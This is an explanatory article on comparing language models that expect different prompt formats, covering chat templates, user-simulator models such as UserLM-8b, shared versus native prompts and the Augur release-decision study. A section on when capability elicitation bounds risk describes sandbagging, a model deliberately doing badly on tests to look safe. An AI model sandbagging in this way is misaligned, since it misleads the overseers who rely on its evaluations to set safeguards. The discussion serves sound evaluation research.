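# Comparing AI models that expect different prompt formats: added instructions, kept dialogue history and underestimated abilities

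## Why the same task can need different prompts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Evaluators give models a fixed set of tasks, each described in a text called a prompt, and score the output. Many evaluations compare two kinds of model. A general-purpose chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, follows varied written instructions in conversation. A task-specialised model has been trained further for one job, such as flagging unsafe text or imitating the people who write to chatbots, and usually has a fixed input and output format.

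A prompt that suits one kind of model can make the other kind look less able than it is. This happens because of the text each model receives and how its training shapes its response to that text.

### From a list of messages to one string

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The common roles are "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for directions about the model's behaviour, which usually come first. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that every chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, rather than receiving the list itself.

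A chat template is the rule that turns the list into that sequence. It adds special tokens, which mark structure instead of representing ordinary words. The special tokens that mark whose turn follows form the role header. Developers reserve space for special tokens when they build a model's vocabulary. For example, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens in which engineers reserved 100 places. They gave the last two to the markers that open and close a message in ChatML, OpenAI's chat format, because later chat versions would need them.

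Templates can differ even between models that share a base model. Hugging Face shows the same chat formatted for two models built on Mistral-7B. The table gives the first message of that chat in each format, with the special tokens described in words.

| Model | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | *(start of text) (instruction opens)* Hello, how are you? *(instruction closes)* |
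| Zephyr-7B | *(user header, line break)* Hello, how are you? *(end marker, line break)* |

Give either model the other's tokens and, Hugging Face warns, performance drops drastically.

Many templates can also add an open assistant header at the end, a role header with nothing after it that marks where the model's answer begins. Without it, a model may keep writing the user's message, which is also a plausible continuation of the string. Mistral-7B-Instruct has no such header, and its answer follows the tag that closes the instruction.

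The chat template is separate from the wording of the prompt. The harness lm-evaluation-harness, which sends prompts to a model and collects the results, has separate settings for the layout of the question and answer choices and for the chat template. An evaluator can therefore get the wording right and the template wrong, or the reverse.

### How training ties a model to a format

Developers train a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example is given to the model as a formatted string, and training makes the desired output more likely after similar strings. This procedure doesn't separate the task from its format, so role headers, line breaks and the order of the parts help to predict the output, as the words do. A model's native format is the input and output format of its training data, or the one its developer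 documents.

Small departures from the format a model was trained on can matter. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a missing line break or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. Such differences can arise because the training software and the deployed chat template may build the same conversation in slightly different ways. Laguna's developers guard against this with software that rebuilds the conversation through the deployed template after every generation step and checks that the result exactly matches the stored training text.

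Developers fine-tune general-purpose chat models on many tasks, each with its own written instruction. This variety improves the models' performance on tasks that were absent from the training, so a new task is nothing unusual for them as long as the prompt states it. Across all these tasks, however, the model nearly always writes the assistant's side of the conversation.

A specialised model can instead be trained to write the user's side of a conversation. For *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b to predict what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A conversation with K turns became K+1 training samples. In the first K, the target was the next user message, given everything said before it and a one-sentence summary of the person's goal. In the last, the target was a special end-of-conversation token.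 The 343,951 training conversations yielded 1,047,930 samples. The team started from the base version of Llama 3 8B because starting from the assistant-tuned version produced a model whose writing was less like people's.

UserLM-8b has thus learned to write a user message after a user header, without needing an instruction to do so. Microsoft documents a single input for the model, the "task intent", which goes in the system message, and cautions that the model is not an assistant.

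Fine-tuning on one prompt does not always make a model more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction throughout, and then tested them on paraphrases of it. The standard deviation of the score across paraphrases fell by about 54–71% in the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and showed no clear change in the 8-billion version. The paraphrases all kept the same task and the same two answer labels, so the result applies to changes in wording, not to larger changes such as different role headers or a different overall layout.

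### One conversation, two prompts

Suppose someone has booked a train for the wrong day and asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot answers, and the task is to write the person's next message. Evaluators want many such messages so they can test a chatbot in conversation without recruiting people.

For a general-purpose chat model, the usual method is a flattened transcript with an appended instruction. A flattened transcript is the conversation pasted as plain text inside one message. An appended instruction is added text that states the task, the allowed answers and the output format. The complete string might run as follows:

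> *(user turn opens)* Here is a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The user wrote: "hi, booked the wrong day for leeds, can i change it". The assistant replied: "Yes, you can change it for a fee until the train leaves. Which day would you like?" The user's goal is to move a train booking to another day. Write the user's next message and nothing else. Keep it short and informal, and do not answer as the assistant. If the user already has what they wanted, write DONE. *(turn ends) (assistant turn opens)*

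*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses the same design. Its role-play prompt combines the earlier turns, separated by labels in capitals, with a summary of the person's intent and a description of a typical user who makes occasional mistakes and avoids effort.

UserLM-8b instead needs the dialogue history kept as separate messages, each with its original role. The prompt string then ends with an open user header.

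> *(system turn opens)* You are a user who wants to move a train booking to another day. *(turn ends) (user turn opens)* hi, booked the wrong day for leeds, can i change it *(turn ends) (assistant turn opens)* Yes, you can change it for a fee until the train leaves. Which day would you like? *(turn ends) (user turn opens)*

A good output would be the same in both cases, perhaps "sunday if theres seats, how much is the fee", but the prompts differ in much more than their wording.

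| | Flattened transcript, appended instruction | Preserved dialogue history |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | At the end, just before the output, and in full | At the beginning, as a goal only; the open user header supplies the rest |
| Special tokens | Three markers, all at the outer edges | Seven markers, around every message |
| Length without markers | 87 words | 42 words |
| Role of the speaker | The assistant, writing on the user's behalf | The user |
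| End of the message | The token that closes an assistant turn | The token that closes a user turn |
| End of the conversation | The ordinary word DONE, which the scoring program must look for | A special token |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. Microsoft's sample code for UserLM-8b stops the output at the end-of-turn token and also blocks the end-of-conversation token, which is sensible for someone who wants the simulated user to keep talking. But an evaluator who copied the code and then scored how well the model ends conversations would record a complete failure caused by a line of the sample code.

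### Elicitation and under-elicitation

The setup is everything around a model that affects its score: format, instructions, history, sampling settings, tools, and the parser that extracts the answer. Elicitation means finding a setup in which a model shows what it can do. Under-elicitation occurs when the setup makes a model score lower than it could.

Giving two models the same preserved dialogue history may not make a comparison fair, because they may continue it in different ways. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 general-purpose models with public weights answer a question, then opened a user header and let each model continue with no instruction. They had to modify the standard templates to do this. The Qwen3.5 models mostly restated the original question (78.5% of the outputs classified). OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly repeated or continued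 the assistant's answer (70.2%), and GLM-4.7 most often produced planning notes (43.0%). Plausible user messages made up between 1.9% and 4.2% of the outputs, depending on the family.

These figures come mainly from runs in which the software always picked the most likely next token. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B went from 0% to 22% genuine follow-ups on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the original 0% was partly due to the sampling setting. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest three other possible causes. The training data may consist largely of single questions, the end-of-turn token may signal that the conversation is complete, and model families may differ in what normally follows a user header. They had no access to the training data and could not rule out the last possibility.

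They deliberately left out the instruction to observe default behaviour, and the low rates are a valid measure of that. The same rates would be badly misleading as a measure of whether these models can write a user's message when asked to. Conversely, a generic prompt can underestimate a fine-tuned model. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, found that a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored 0% under a generic prompt and 73% under its own prompt on the same 11 business decisions.

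Giving two models the same text therefore doesn't test them under the same conditions. But if each model gets a different prompt, its score also depends on the quality of that prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews how large that effect can be. Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompt changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. Most of this evidence concerns older models, such as Llama-2-70B-chat, whose best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. The size of the gap may well be different in current models.

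In Sadrieh's experiments on four models, on average 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. An evaluator who picks a prompt after looking at five conversations may just have picked the one that suits those five.

In the train example, suppose the evaluator spends an afternoon improving the chat model's appended instruction but copies the UserLM-8b prompt unchanged from Microsoft's page. If the chat model then scores a few points higher, the extra work on its prompt is as plausible an explanation as a difference between the models.

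A model's native prompt format does not always give the best results. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models, including LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, on 200 questions with and without their own chat templates, keeping the content of the prompt fixed. The template lowered accuracy on all six, usually by a substantial amount. These were small models given one worked example in the prompt, so the finding may not apply to long conversations or larger models. It is still a good reason to try the native format first and then compare it with others.

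Published comparisons tend to compromise. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compared its own user-imitating models with two earlier ones that had different system prompts. It kept the earlier models' prompts and added only the task intent and the end-of-conversation tag, to match the task without taking the models too far from their training. Each earlier model therefore ran close to its native format, but the scores still reflected differences in the quality of the system prompts.

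## Choosing what the comparison should measure

Before writing any prompts, the evaluator has to decide which parts of the setup will be the same for every model and which may differ. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for choosing a model for an application, makes this an explicit step. For each comparison, the evaluator divides the recorded settings into those under test, such as the model or the prompt variant, and those that must stay constant, such as the scoring rules.

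### Four designs

The simplest design gives both models the same prompt. In the train example, the evaluator could use the instruction from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which asks for only the next user message. The scores then show how well each model handles this wording and layout. UserLM-8b would be at a disadvantage because the instruction is less familiar to it than to the chat model. Using UserLM-8b's format for both would put the chat model at a disadvantage for the same reason.

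A second option is to run each model in the format its developer documents, which shows how well the model works when people use it as intended. This applies the same rule to every model, but developers differ in how well they document their formats and how much work they put into finding a good prompt. The difference can put general-purpose chat models at a disadvantage, because their developers document a chat template but usually no prompt for the task being tested.

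Alternatively, the evaluator can search for the best setup for each model, to find out what the model can do. This fits the definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), where a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The prompts can differ completely, so the evaluator should hold the search effort equal instead. This approach puts the model whose format the evaluator knows less well at a disadvantage. For example, a team that works only with chat models may never think of ending a prompt with an open user header.

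Finally, an evaluator who is deciding which model to use can test each one in the setup planned for deployment. The job, the budget and the technical constraints are the same for every model, but the prompts may differ. This design disadvantages models that don't suit the existing software. For example, a specialised model will do badly in a product that sends every model a flattened transcript. That result is fair if the buyer can't change the software, but otherwise it is misleading.

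*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* gives an example of a measure based on use. Every simulator received the same 2,000 task intents and talked to the same assistant, Qwen3.5-9B. A simulated conversation counted as valid only if it passed basic quality checks, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the intent and was classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors. The new model, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier simulator. The study also estimated the cost of 100 valid conversations, which is close to what a buyer wants to know.

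The same study found that only 10.2% of the conversations from GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose model, passed the naturalness test. The prompted models all used a prompting strategy from Naous and colleagues' earlier work, so the figure applies to GPT-5.6-Sol under that strategy, and a different prompt might have raised it.

### The dispute over a shared prompt

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, argued for a shared prompt. In task-oriented dialogue, a system helps a person do something specific, such as book a hotel, and has to keep track of what the person has asked for. Hudeček and Dušek tested five general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, with plain prompts meant to suit all of them, because they wanted to see what the models could do out of the box. They argued that extensive prompt tuning would cancel the practical advantage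 of not having to fine-tune a model, and that robustness to the prompt is itself a merit. A shared prompt also takes little work to prepare, and it rules out different prompts as the explanation for a difference in scores.

Their own study shows how hard the principle is to follow. They made some changes for individual models because the output format that worked varied between models. The specialised models never received the shared prompt, since their scores came from earlier papers. On MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking, the best specialised model recorded all the user's requests correctly in 60% of turns, compared with 13% for ChatGPT without examples and 27% with a few.

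Some of that gap may come from the prompt. When Hudeček and Dušek read failed dialogues, they found errors that better prompts or more forgiving parsers could probably fix, such as badly structured output. They also found errors that prompts probably couldn't fix, such as offering places that weren't in the database. The scores combine both kinds, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of ability.

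The value of robustness depends on who writes the prompts. It matters for a public chatbot, because people phrase their requests in many different ways, but it adds little to a component that always receives the same string from the same software. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that people who develop models may care about performance across many phrasings, while people who build an application may care about each model's best prompt. The choice affected the paper's results on one benchmark, where models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each used its best prompts, but did worse on the average over all prompts.

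The main objection to using a shared prompt is that the comparison then partly measures how familiar each model is with the format. Even a single word can favour one model over another. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's average performance by 28% but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, measured how a ranking changes when each model gets its own prompt. They ranked five models released in 2024, whose names they withheld, on eight datasets with a standard prompt. They then used software to improve the instructions for each model and ranked the models again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.23, which means that about six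 of the ten possible pairs of models kept their order and four swapped.

The effect varied widely by task. The ranking barely changed on a task that sorted requests into three categories (0.95) and mostly reversed on one where the model played a consultant (−0.40). On GSM8K, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place. But Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so chance may explain part of these changes.

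Other results are less dramatic. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best-performing prompt changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks, but o3 Mini stayed first overall. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tried 58 prompts on six models and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. But for almost all pairs of models, the prompts that worked best for one were only weakly related to those that worked best for the other.

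Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how evaluators score the answers. They gave seven general-purpose models 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual automatic scoring compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With this method, the rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.30. The correlation rose to 0.92 when another language model judged whether each written answer was right. On a set of mathematics problems, where the automatic scoring could recognise equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable under both methods.

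This is good evidence that an evaluator should fix the scoring before blaming the prompt, but it doesn't settle the dispute. For the same four models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation reached only 0.50 even with a model as judge. A judge also needs its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, using one fixed judge and five paraphrases of its prompt. On a question-answering task, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

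More importantly, Hua and colleagues tested only models trained to follow varied instructions. Their result supports using a shared prompt to compare such models with each other, provided the scoring accepts every correct answer. It is little evidence of how a specialised model performs outside its own format, where the loss of performance can be total, as it was in *Augur*.

### One official prompt per model

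Using each model's documented format avoids the worst of these losses, but it has its own problems. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) compared 55 retrieval models, which find the documents relevant to a query, on 551 tasks. Some of these models expect a short prefix or instruction before the text. The E5 models, for example, expect "query:" before a query and "passage:" before a document. The benchmark gave each model at most one official prompt for queries and one for documents, and used the same prompts on every task. Only 20 models had an official prompt for queries, so the other 35 ran without one.

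Tateno concedes that using a single retrieval prompt may be unfair to models designed to switch instructions by task, because it may not bring out their true performance. But searching for a prompt for each task would have given those models a kind of tuning that models without prompts can't use. Tateno therefore presents the scores as performance under the official base prompt and leaves tuning by task to future work.

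Even a small unfairness can affect the ranking. When Tateno repeatedly resampled the tasks, the models in second to fourth place, which were about 0.1 points apart, swapped places 31–45% of the time. A prompt that lowered one of their scores by half a point could easily decide the order.

HAKARI-Bench also shows that one evaluation can mix designs. Many of the models turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Tateno followed the documentation for the prompts, but on each task tried two common measures of how close two embeddings are and reported the higher score. Although both rules applied to every model of this type, readers need to know both to interpret the scores.

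An official prompt isn't neutral either. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models with about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 tasks. They compared the results with the models' published scores on MTEB, a public leaderboard that uses one prompt per task, supplied by either the task or the model's developer. The BGE models' published scores on three tasks were near the bottom of the range from the other prompts. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's published score on one retrieval task was near the top of its range. Most models' published scores were above their own median across the tested prompts.

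Developers can gain from this unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. Bge-large rose from fifth place to third when Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave it its best prompts and left the other models on their defaults. A comparison that uses each model's documented format therefore partly measures how hard each developer looked for a good prompt.

### Why the purpose changes the cost of an error

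Suppose that model A could score 60 on a test in its best setup and model B could score 55. The shortfall is the number of points that the actual setup costs a model. The measured gap between the models is then

> measured gap = true gap − (shortfall of A − shortfall of B)

If the setup lowers A's score from 60 to 48 and B's from 55 to 43, the ranking and the 5-point gap are still correct. If it lowers A's score by 12 points but B's by only 2, they score 48 and 53, and the ranking is wrong. A shortfall can therefore change the ranking only if it differs between models.

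Suppose the test measures a dangerous ability, and a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can score 50 or more. With the equal shortfall of 12 points, both models wrongly appear to be safe. Any underestimate makes a judgement that a model lacks an ability less reliable, even if the underestimate is the same for every model.

Overestimates of ability matter too. If an evaluator tries 100 prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. In a ranking, this favours the model that had more attempts. In a safety test, overestimating ability is the more cautious error, but it may lead to safeguards that the model doesn't need.

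### When elicitation can bound risk

The best score an evaluator finds shows that a model can do at least that well. A safety judgement needs an upper limit, a level of performance that the model will not exceed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what an evaluator would have to show to infer that limit from the best score.

One route is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. This requires three claims:

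1. The evaluator has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. The post's examples are sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in order to look safe), reluctance to cause harm, and imitating what a person would do instead of using a better method.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them. This is plausible for behaviour that would also have shown up during that training.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

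The other option is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. The evaluator then has to show that the model would also underperform on the training tasks, and that training removes the underperformance.

The post's argument also covers prompts in the wrong format, which the post doesn't mention, but they expose a weak point in it. A general-purpose model meets many kinds of instruction in training, so trouble with an ordinary instruction would probably have appeared there. A specialised model has seen only one format, so its training gave trouble with a generic prompt no chance to appear, and the second claim fails. A low score under a shared prompt is therefore especially weak evidence that a specialised model lacks an ability.

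The obvious first remedy is to run the model in its native format. An evaluator could also fine-tune it on examples in the test's format, which fits the conditions of the second route well because every training example would contain the mismatch. Whether this works in a given case is an empirical question, as Redwood Research says of elicitation generally. To check, an evaluator could take a specialised model with a known score in its native format, give colleagues only the generic prompt, and see whether they can recover that score. Success would support the method, but only for performance up to the known score.

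The post's view that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging also concerned only the models of its time, so newer models need fresh evidence. The post considers only deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. When people might misuse a model, the limit holds only if the testers are at least as good at elicitation as those people, and it may no longer hold once someone publishes a better technique. This is a particular concern for models with public weights, which the developer can't withdraw. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute publish guidance on elicitation partly because testers need to search thoroughly.

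### Matching the design to the decision

| Decision | Design | What to hold equal | Main error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model copes best with instructions that people write themselves? | Shared prompt, in several wordings | The text of each prompt | Mistaking an unfamiliar format for a lack of ability |
| Does each model work as its developer describes? | Documented format | The rule for choosing the prompt | Crediting the model for its developer's prompt search |
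| Which model has more of an ability? | Best setup found for each | The effort spent on each model | Searching harder for one model than for another |
| Does a model lack a dangerous ability? | Best setup found, with fine-tuning where possible | Nothing; each model needs a thorough search | Any underestimate |
| Which model should go into a product? | Setup planned for deployment | The job, budget and constraints | Keeping a setup built for the previous model when it could change |

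## Adding explicit instructions for general-purpose models

Unless evaluators copy an existing setup, they have to write the instruction for the general-purpose chat model themselves. A task-specialised model has learned much of its task from training examples. The added instruction has to contain the same information in words, and anything it leaves out can lower the chat model's score.

### What the instruction must contain

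The instruction has to set the model's role. In the train example, the model should write the passenger's next message, not the assistant's. When a chat model answers in an assistant turn, only the instruction indicates that it should write as the passenger. The role should also fit the rest of the prompt. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that these models sometimes ignore other instructions in order to stay consistent with a role.

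If the task is to choose a label, the instruction also has to define the labels, because their names can be ambiguous. Augur, a system from PayPal, recommends one of five actions for a planned product or policy change: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Khedar and colleagues count Slack's 2022 decision to limit free workspaces to 90 days of history as "segment", their label for decisions that end in different lasting rules for different groups. Without that definition, a model could choose "ship" because Slack went ahead with the change.

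A tie-breaking rule covers cases that seem to fit two labels. Khedar and colleagues needed one for "ship" and "segment". If a single rule applies to everyone, the label is "ship", even when the rule affects some users more than others. A model that flags unsafe text needs similar rules, such as one for a message that quotes a threat to report it.

The output format should include the exact spelling of every allowed answer, because many scoring programs accept nothing else. Some models tested on Augur's task answered "delay_release", which the scorer rejected because only "delay" was on the list. Finally, a stopping rule states when the output should end and, in a simulated conversation, when the person would leave.

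Adding rules can make a model less likely to follow all of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules about things like length and required words. With 10 rules, the share of essays that followed every rule ranged from 59% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. The range fell to 9–31% with 40 rules, and no model exceeded 2% with 80. Label definitions are a different kind of rule, so these results may not apply to them, but the results are still a reason to cut any instruction that doesn't affect the score.

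Rules can also contradict each other. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss models two conflicting rules. Among replies that followed one of them, 72–95% followed the first rule when both were in one message, but only 23–63% did when they were in separate messages. A contradiction can therefore have a different result in a flattened transcript than in a preserved dialogue history. Order seems to matter less when rules don't conflict. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list and how often models followed it.

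### Where to put it

The instruction can go in the system message, or in the user's message before or after the material. Google Cloud recommends putting it after very long material, such as a whole book. It also suggests putting prohibitions and format requirements last in complex requests, because the models may ignore them if they come too early.

In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) tested the same text in all three places. Seven models, from Gemma 3 12B to Mistral Large 3, answered 300 multiple-choice medical questions. The instruction was to reason under eight headings in a fixed order and not to choose an answer too early. The table shows the share of responses that passed all eight automatic checks on this procedure and the share of correct answers.

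| Place of the instruction | Passed all eight checks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | – | 60.9% |
| System message | 88.8% | 60.4% |
| Before the question | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| System message and after the question | 94.5% | 60.6% |

Where the instructions were placed changed procedure-following scores by a few points and had no clear effect on accuracy. Putting a single copy of them last gave no general advantage. Adding a second copy raised the average pass rate from 90.2% to 93.2% but also made the models slightly more likely to commit to an answer too early. The gains were often hard for a person to see. In a blind check of 30 pairs where the software had recorded an improvement, the reviewer preferred the improved response in 10 and called the other 20 ties.

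Such small differences can still matter when a program reads the output. Lavrenko tried the second copy in a system that edits a model's reasoning as the model writes it. The success rate on 1,000 cases of one medical task rose from 84.2% to 97.1%, while a different measure fell from 78.6% to 73.8%.

The best place for the instructions also depends on the model. Eliav tested prompts with 160 rules and found that moving the rules from the system message to the start of the user's message raised the share followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same move lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for the smaller Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who put the instructions in the same place for every model would therefore have favoured some of them. However, few appended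 instructions contain 160 rules, and the effect may be smaller with ten.

The position of an instruction matters more in long documents than in short questions. *MGAL* (2026) had models fill in blanks throughout a long text and moved the instructions, along with the candidate answers, to different points in it. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instructions and fell for those further away. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that placing an instruction after a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, generally worked better than placing it before, but the differences were minor and some models did slightly better with the instruction first.

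An instruction's content probably matters more than its position. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions in the system message, the user's message and the description of a tool, and also tested repeating them. Compliance ranged from 26% in the tool description to 65% with repetition, but content explained four times as much of the variation as position.

An evaluator testing placement should change one thing at a time. Moving text from the system message to the end of the user's message changes both the message type and the position in the prompt. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the two by adding a third placement, just before the question in the user's message. Comparing this placement with the system message shows the effect of message type, and comparing it with the end of the user's message shows the effect of position.

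### Fifty release decisions

The study of Augur shows how much a missing definition can lower a model's score. Augur reads documents about a planned change, invents people who would be affected by it, simulates their discussion and then recommends an action. Khedar and colleagues tested models on 50 real decisions, ten for each of five possible actions, so random guessing would score about 20%. The models received only material from before the outcome.

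| Label | What happened to the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | It went ahead as announced, with one rule for everyone | Apple's removal of the headphone jack from the iPhone 7 |
| Revise | The organisation changed or reversed it because of the reaction | The price increase for Xbox Live Gold |
| Delay | The organisation postponed it, then generally went ahead | The launch of Samsung's Galaxy Fold |
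| Segment | It ended in two lasting rules for two groups | Meta's block on news in Canada |
| Mitigate | The organisation kept it but added concessions or safeguards | Apple's AirTag, with stronger protection against stalking |

The labels record what happened rather than what would have been wise, so a model that gives sensible advice can be marked wrong, especially if the prompt doesn't explain the labels.

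The main experiment used only Augur's last stage, where a model reads the collected evidence and chooses an action. Each model answered the same 50 cases twice, once with Augur's normal prompt and once with the same prompt plus a block of text that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Usual prompt | With the added block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 62% | 78% |
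| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 56% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 60% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 54% | 40% |

With the usual prompt, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B beat all three frontier models, and each difference was significant in a test that paired the answers case by case. With the added block, the same test found no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and any of the frontier models. Khedar and colleagues conclude that the frontier models had to guess the definitions under the usual prompt, while the fine-tuned model was already adapted to it.

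The errors fit this explanation. Only ten of the 50 decisions were "mitigate" cases, but Sonnet 5 gave that answer 36 times, GPT-5.2 35 times and Opus 4.8 33 times. Adding safeguards sounds like reasonable advice for almost any risky launch. With the block added, the counts fell to between 16 and 19. The block contained both definitions and a warning against hedging, and the experiment can't show which caused the drop.

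The fine-tuned model gave "mitigate" about as often with the block as without it, but it recognised eight of the ten "segment" cases with the block and only two without it. Here the definitions are a more likely cause of the improvement than the warning. They evidently supplied something the model hadn't learned in fine-tuning, so an appended instruction can help a specialised model too.

Of the 14 models that Khedar and colleagues tested, 11 improved with the block, one stayed the same and two got worse. Fine-tuning still helped when the block was included, but its measured benefit depended heavily on the prompt. It improved Qwen3-32B by 6 points under the usual prompt and by 20 points with the block, while Llama-3-8B gained 44 points under the usual prompt and 32 with the block.

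Khedar and colleagues also ran all of Augur's stages with frontier models. Opus 4.8 scored 40%, GPT-5.2 scored 36% and a mixture of models scored 14%. The researchers attribute the low scores to the extra stages, which they say pushed the models towards "mitigate". But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 scored only 44% and 38% when they ran just the last stage without the block, so missing definitions could explain much of their low scores across all the stages.

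A fairer test included the definitions throughout and compared a decision's title alone with the title plus the simulated discussion. Adding the discussion raised the average score of four models by 5.5 points, just short of the 6-point threshold for success that Khedar and colleagues had set in advance. GPT-5.2 rose from 46% to 66%, while Opus 4.8 fell from 84% to 80%.

### What 50 cases can support

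Each case is worth two percentage points, so the final scores are less precise than they look. The fine-tuned model's 78% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 87%. It beat GPT-5.2 by 12 points with the block in place, but the published counts imply an interval for that gap of about −2 to 26 points. As Khedar and colleagues stress, the lack of a significant difference is therefore not evidence that the two models are equally good.

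Repeating a run can also change the result. Opus 4.8 scored 68% in the main experiment and 80% in a later session under what should have been the same conditions. The second score would have put it slightly ahead of the fine-tuned model.

The evidence that the instruction block helped the frontier models is much stronger than the evidence that it removed the fine-tuned model's lead. All three frontier models gained 24 to 34 points, and each gain was statistically significant. But a lead can stop being significant without shrinking much. The lead over Opus 4.8 fell from 18 points to 10, a change of only four cases. A direct test would compare how much each model gained from the block, case by case.

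The researchers labeled the test set in a single pass with help from Opus 4.8, one of the models they were testing, and no independent person checked the labels. The decisions were also public and often famous, so the models may have remembered what happened. The researchers checked for overlap with their own fine-tuning data, but they couldn't check the text the companies had originally used to train the models. Some titles in the list of cases also reveal the answer. For example, "Apple AirPods — Postpone the October Retail Launch" is a "delay" case. If the models saw those titles, that may explain part of Opus 4.8's score of 84% from titles alone.

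### The reverse result

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's fall from 73% to 0% comes from a smaller experiment with 11 cases, in which Khedar and colleagues replaced Augur's prompt with a generic instruction to give a verdict. They also tested the untuned Qwen3-32B and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. All three models got between six and eight cases right with Augur's prompt and did far worse with the generic one.

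The models had begun to invent labels such as "proceed_with_mitigations" and "rollback". Khedar and colleagues write the effect as a product:

> score = share of answers that use an allowed label × accuracy among those answers

A model scores zero if every answer uses an invented label, however good its judgement is. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B shows the same effect under the usual prompt. Only 15 of its 50 answers were readable, and three of those were right, so it scored 20% on the readable answers but 6% overall.

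The two experiments are consistent. The fine-tuned model's score rose when the block added information to a prompt the model already handled well, and it collapsed when the generic instruction replaced that prompt. For an evaluator, this suggests adding definitions to a specialised model's usual prompt instead of giving it the chat model's prompt.

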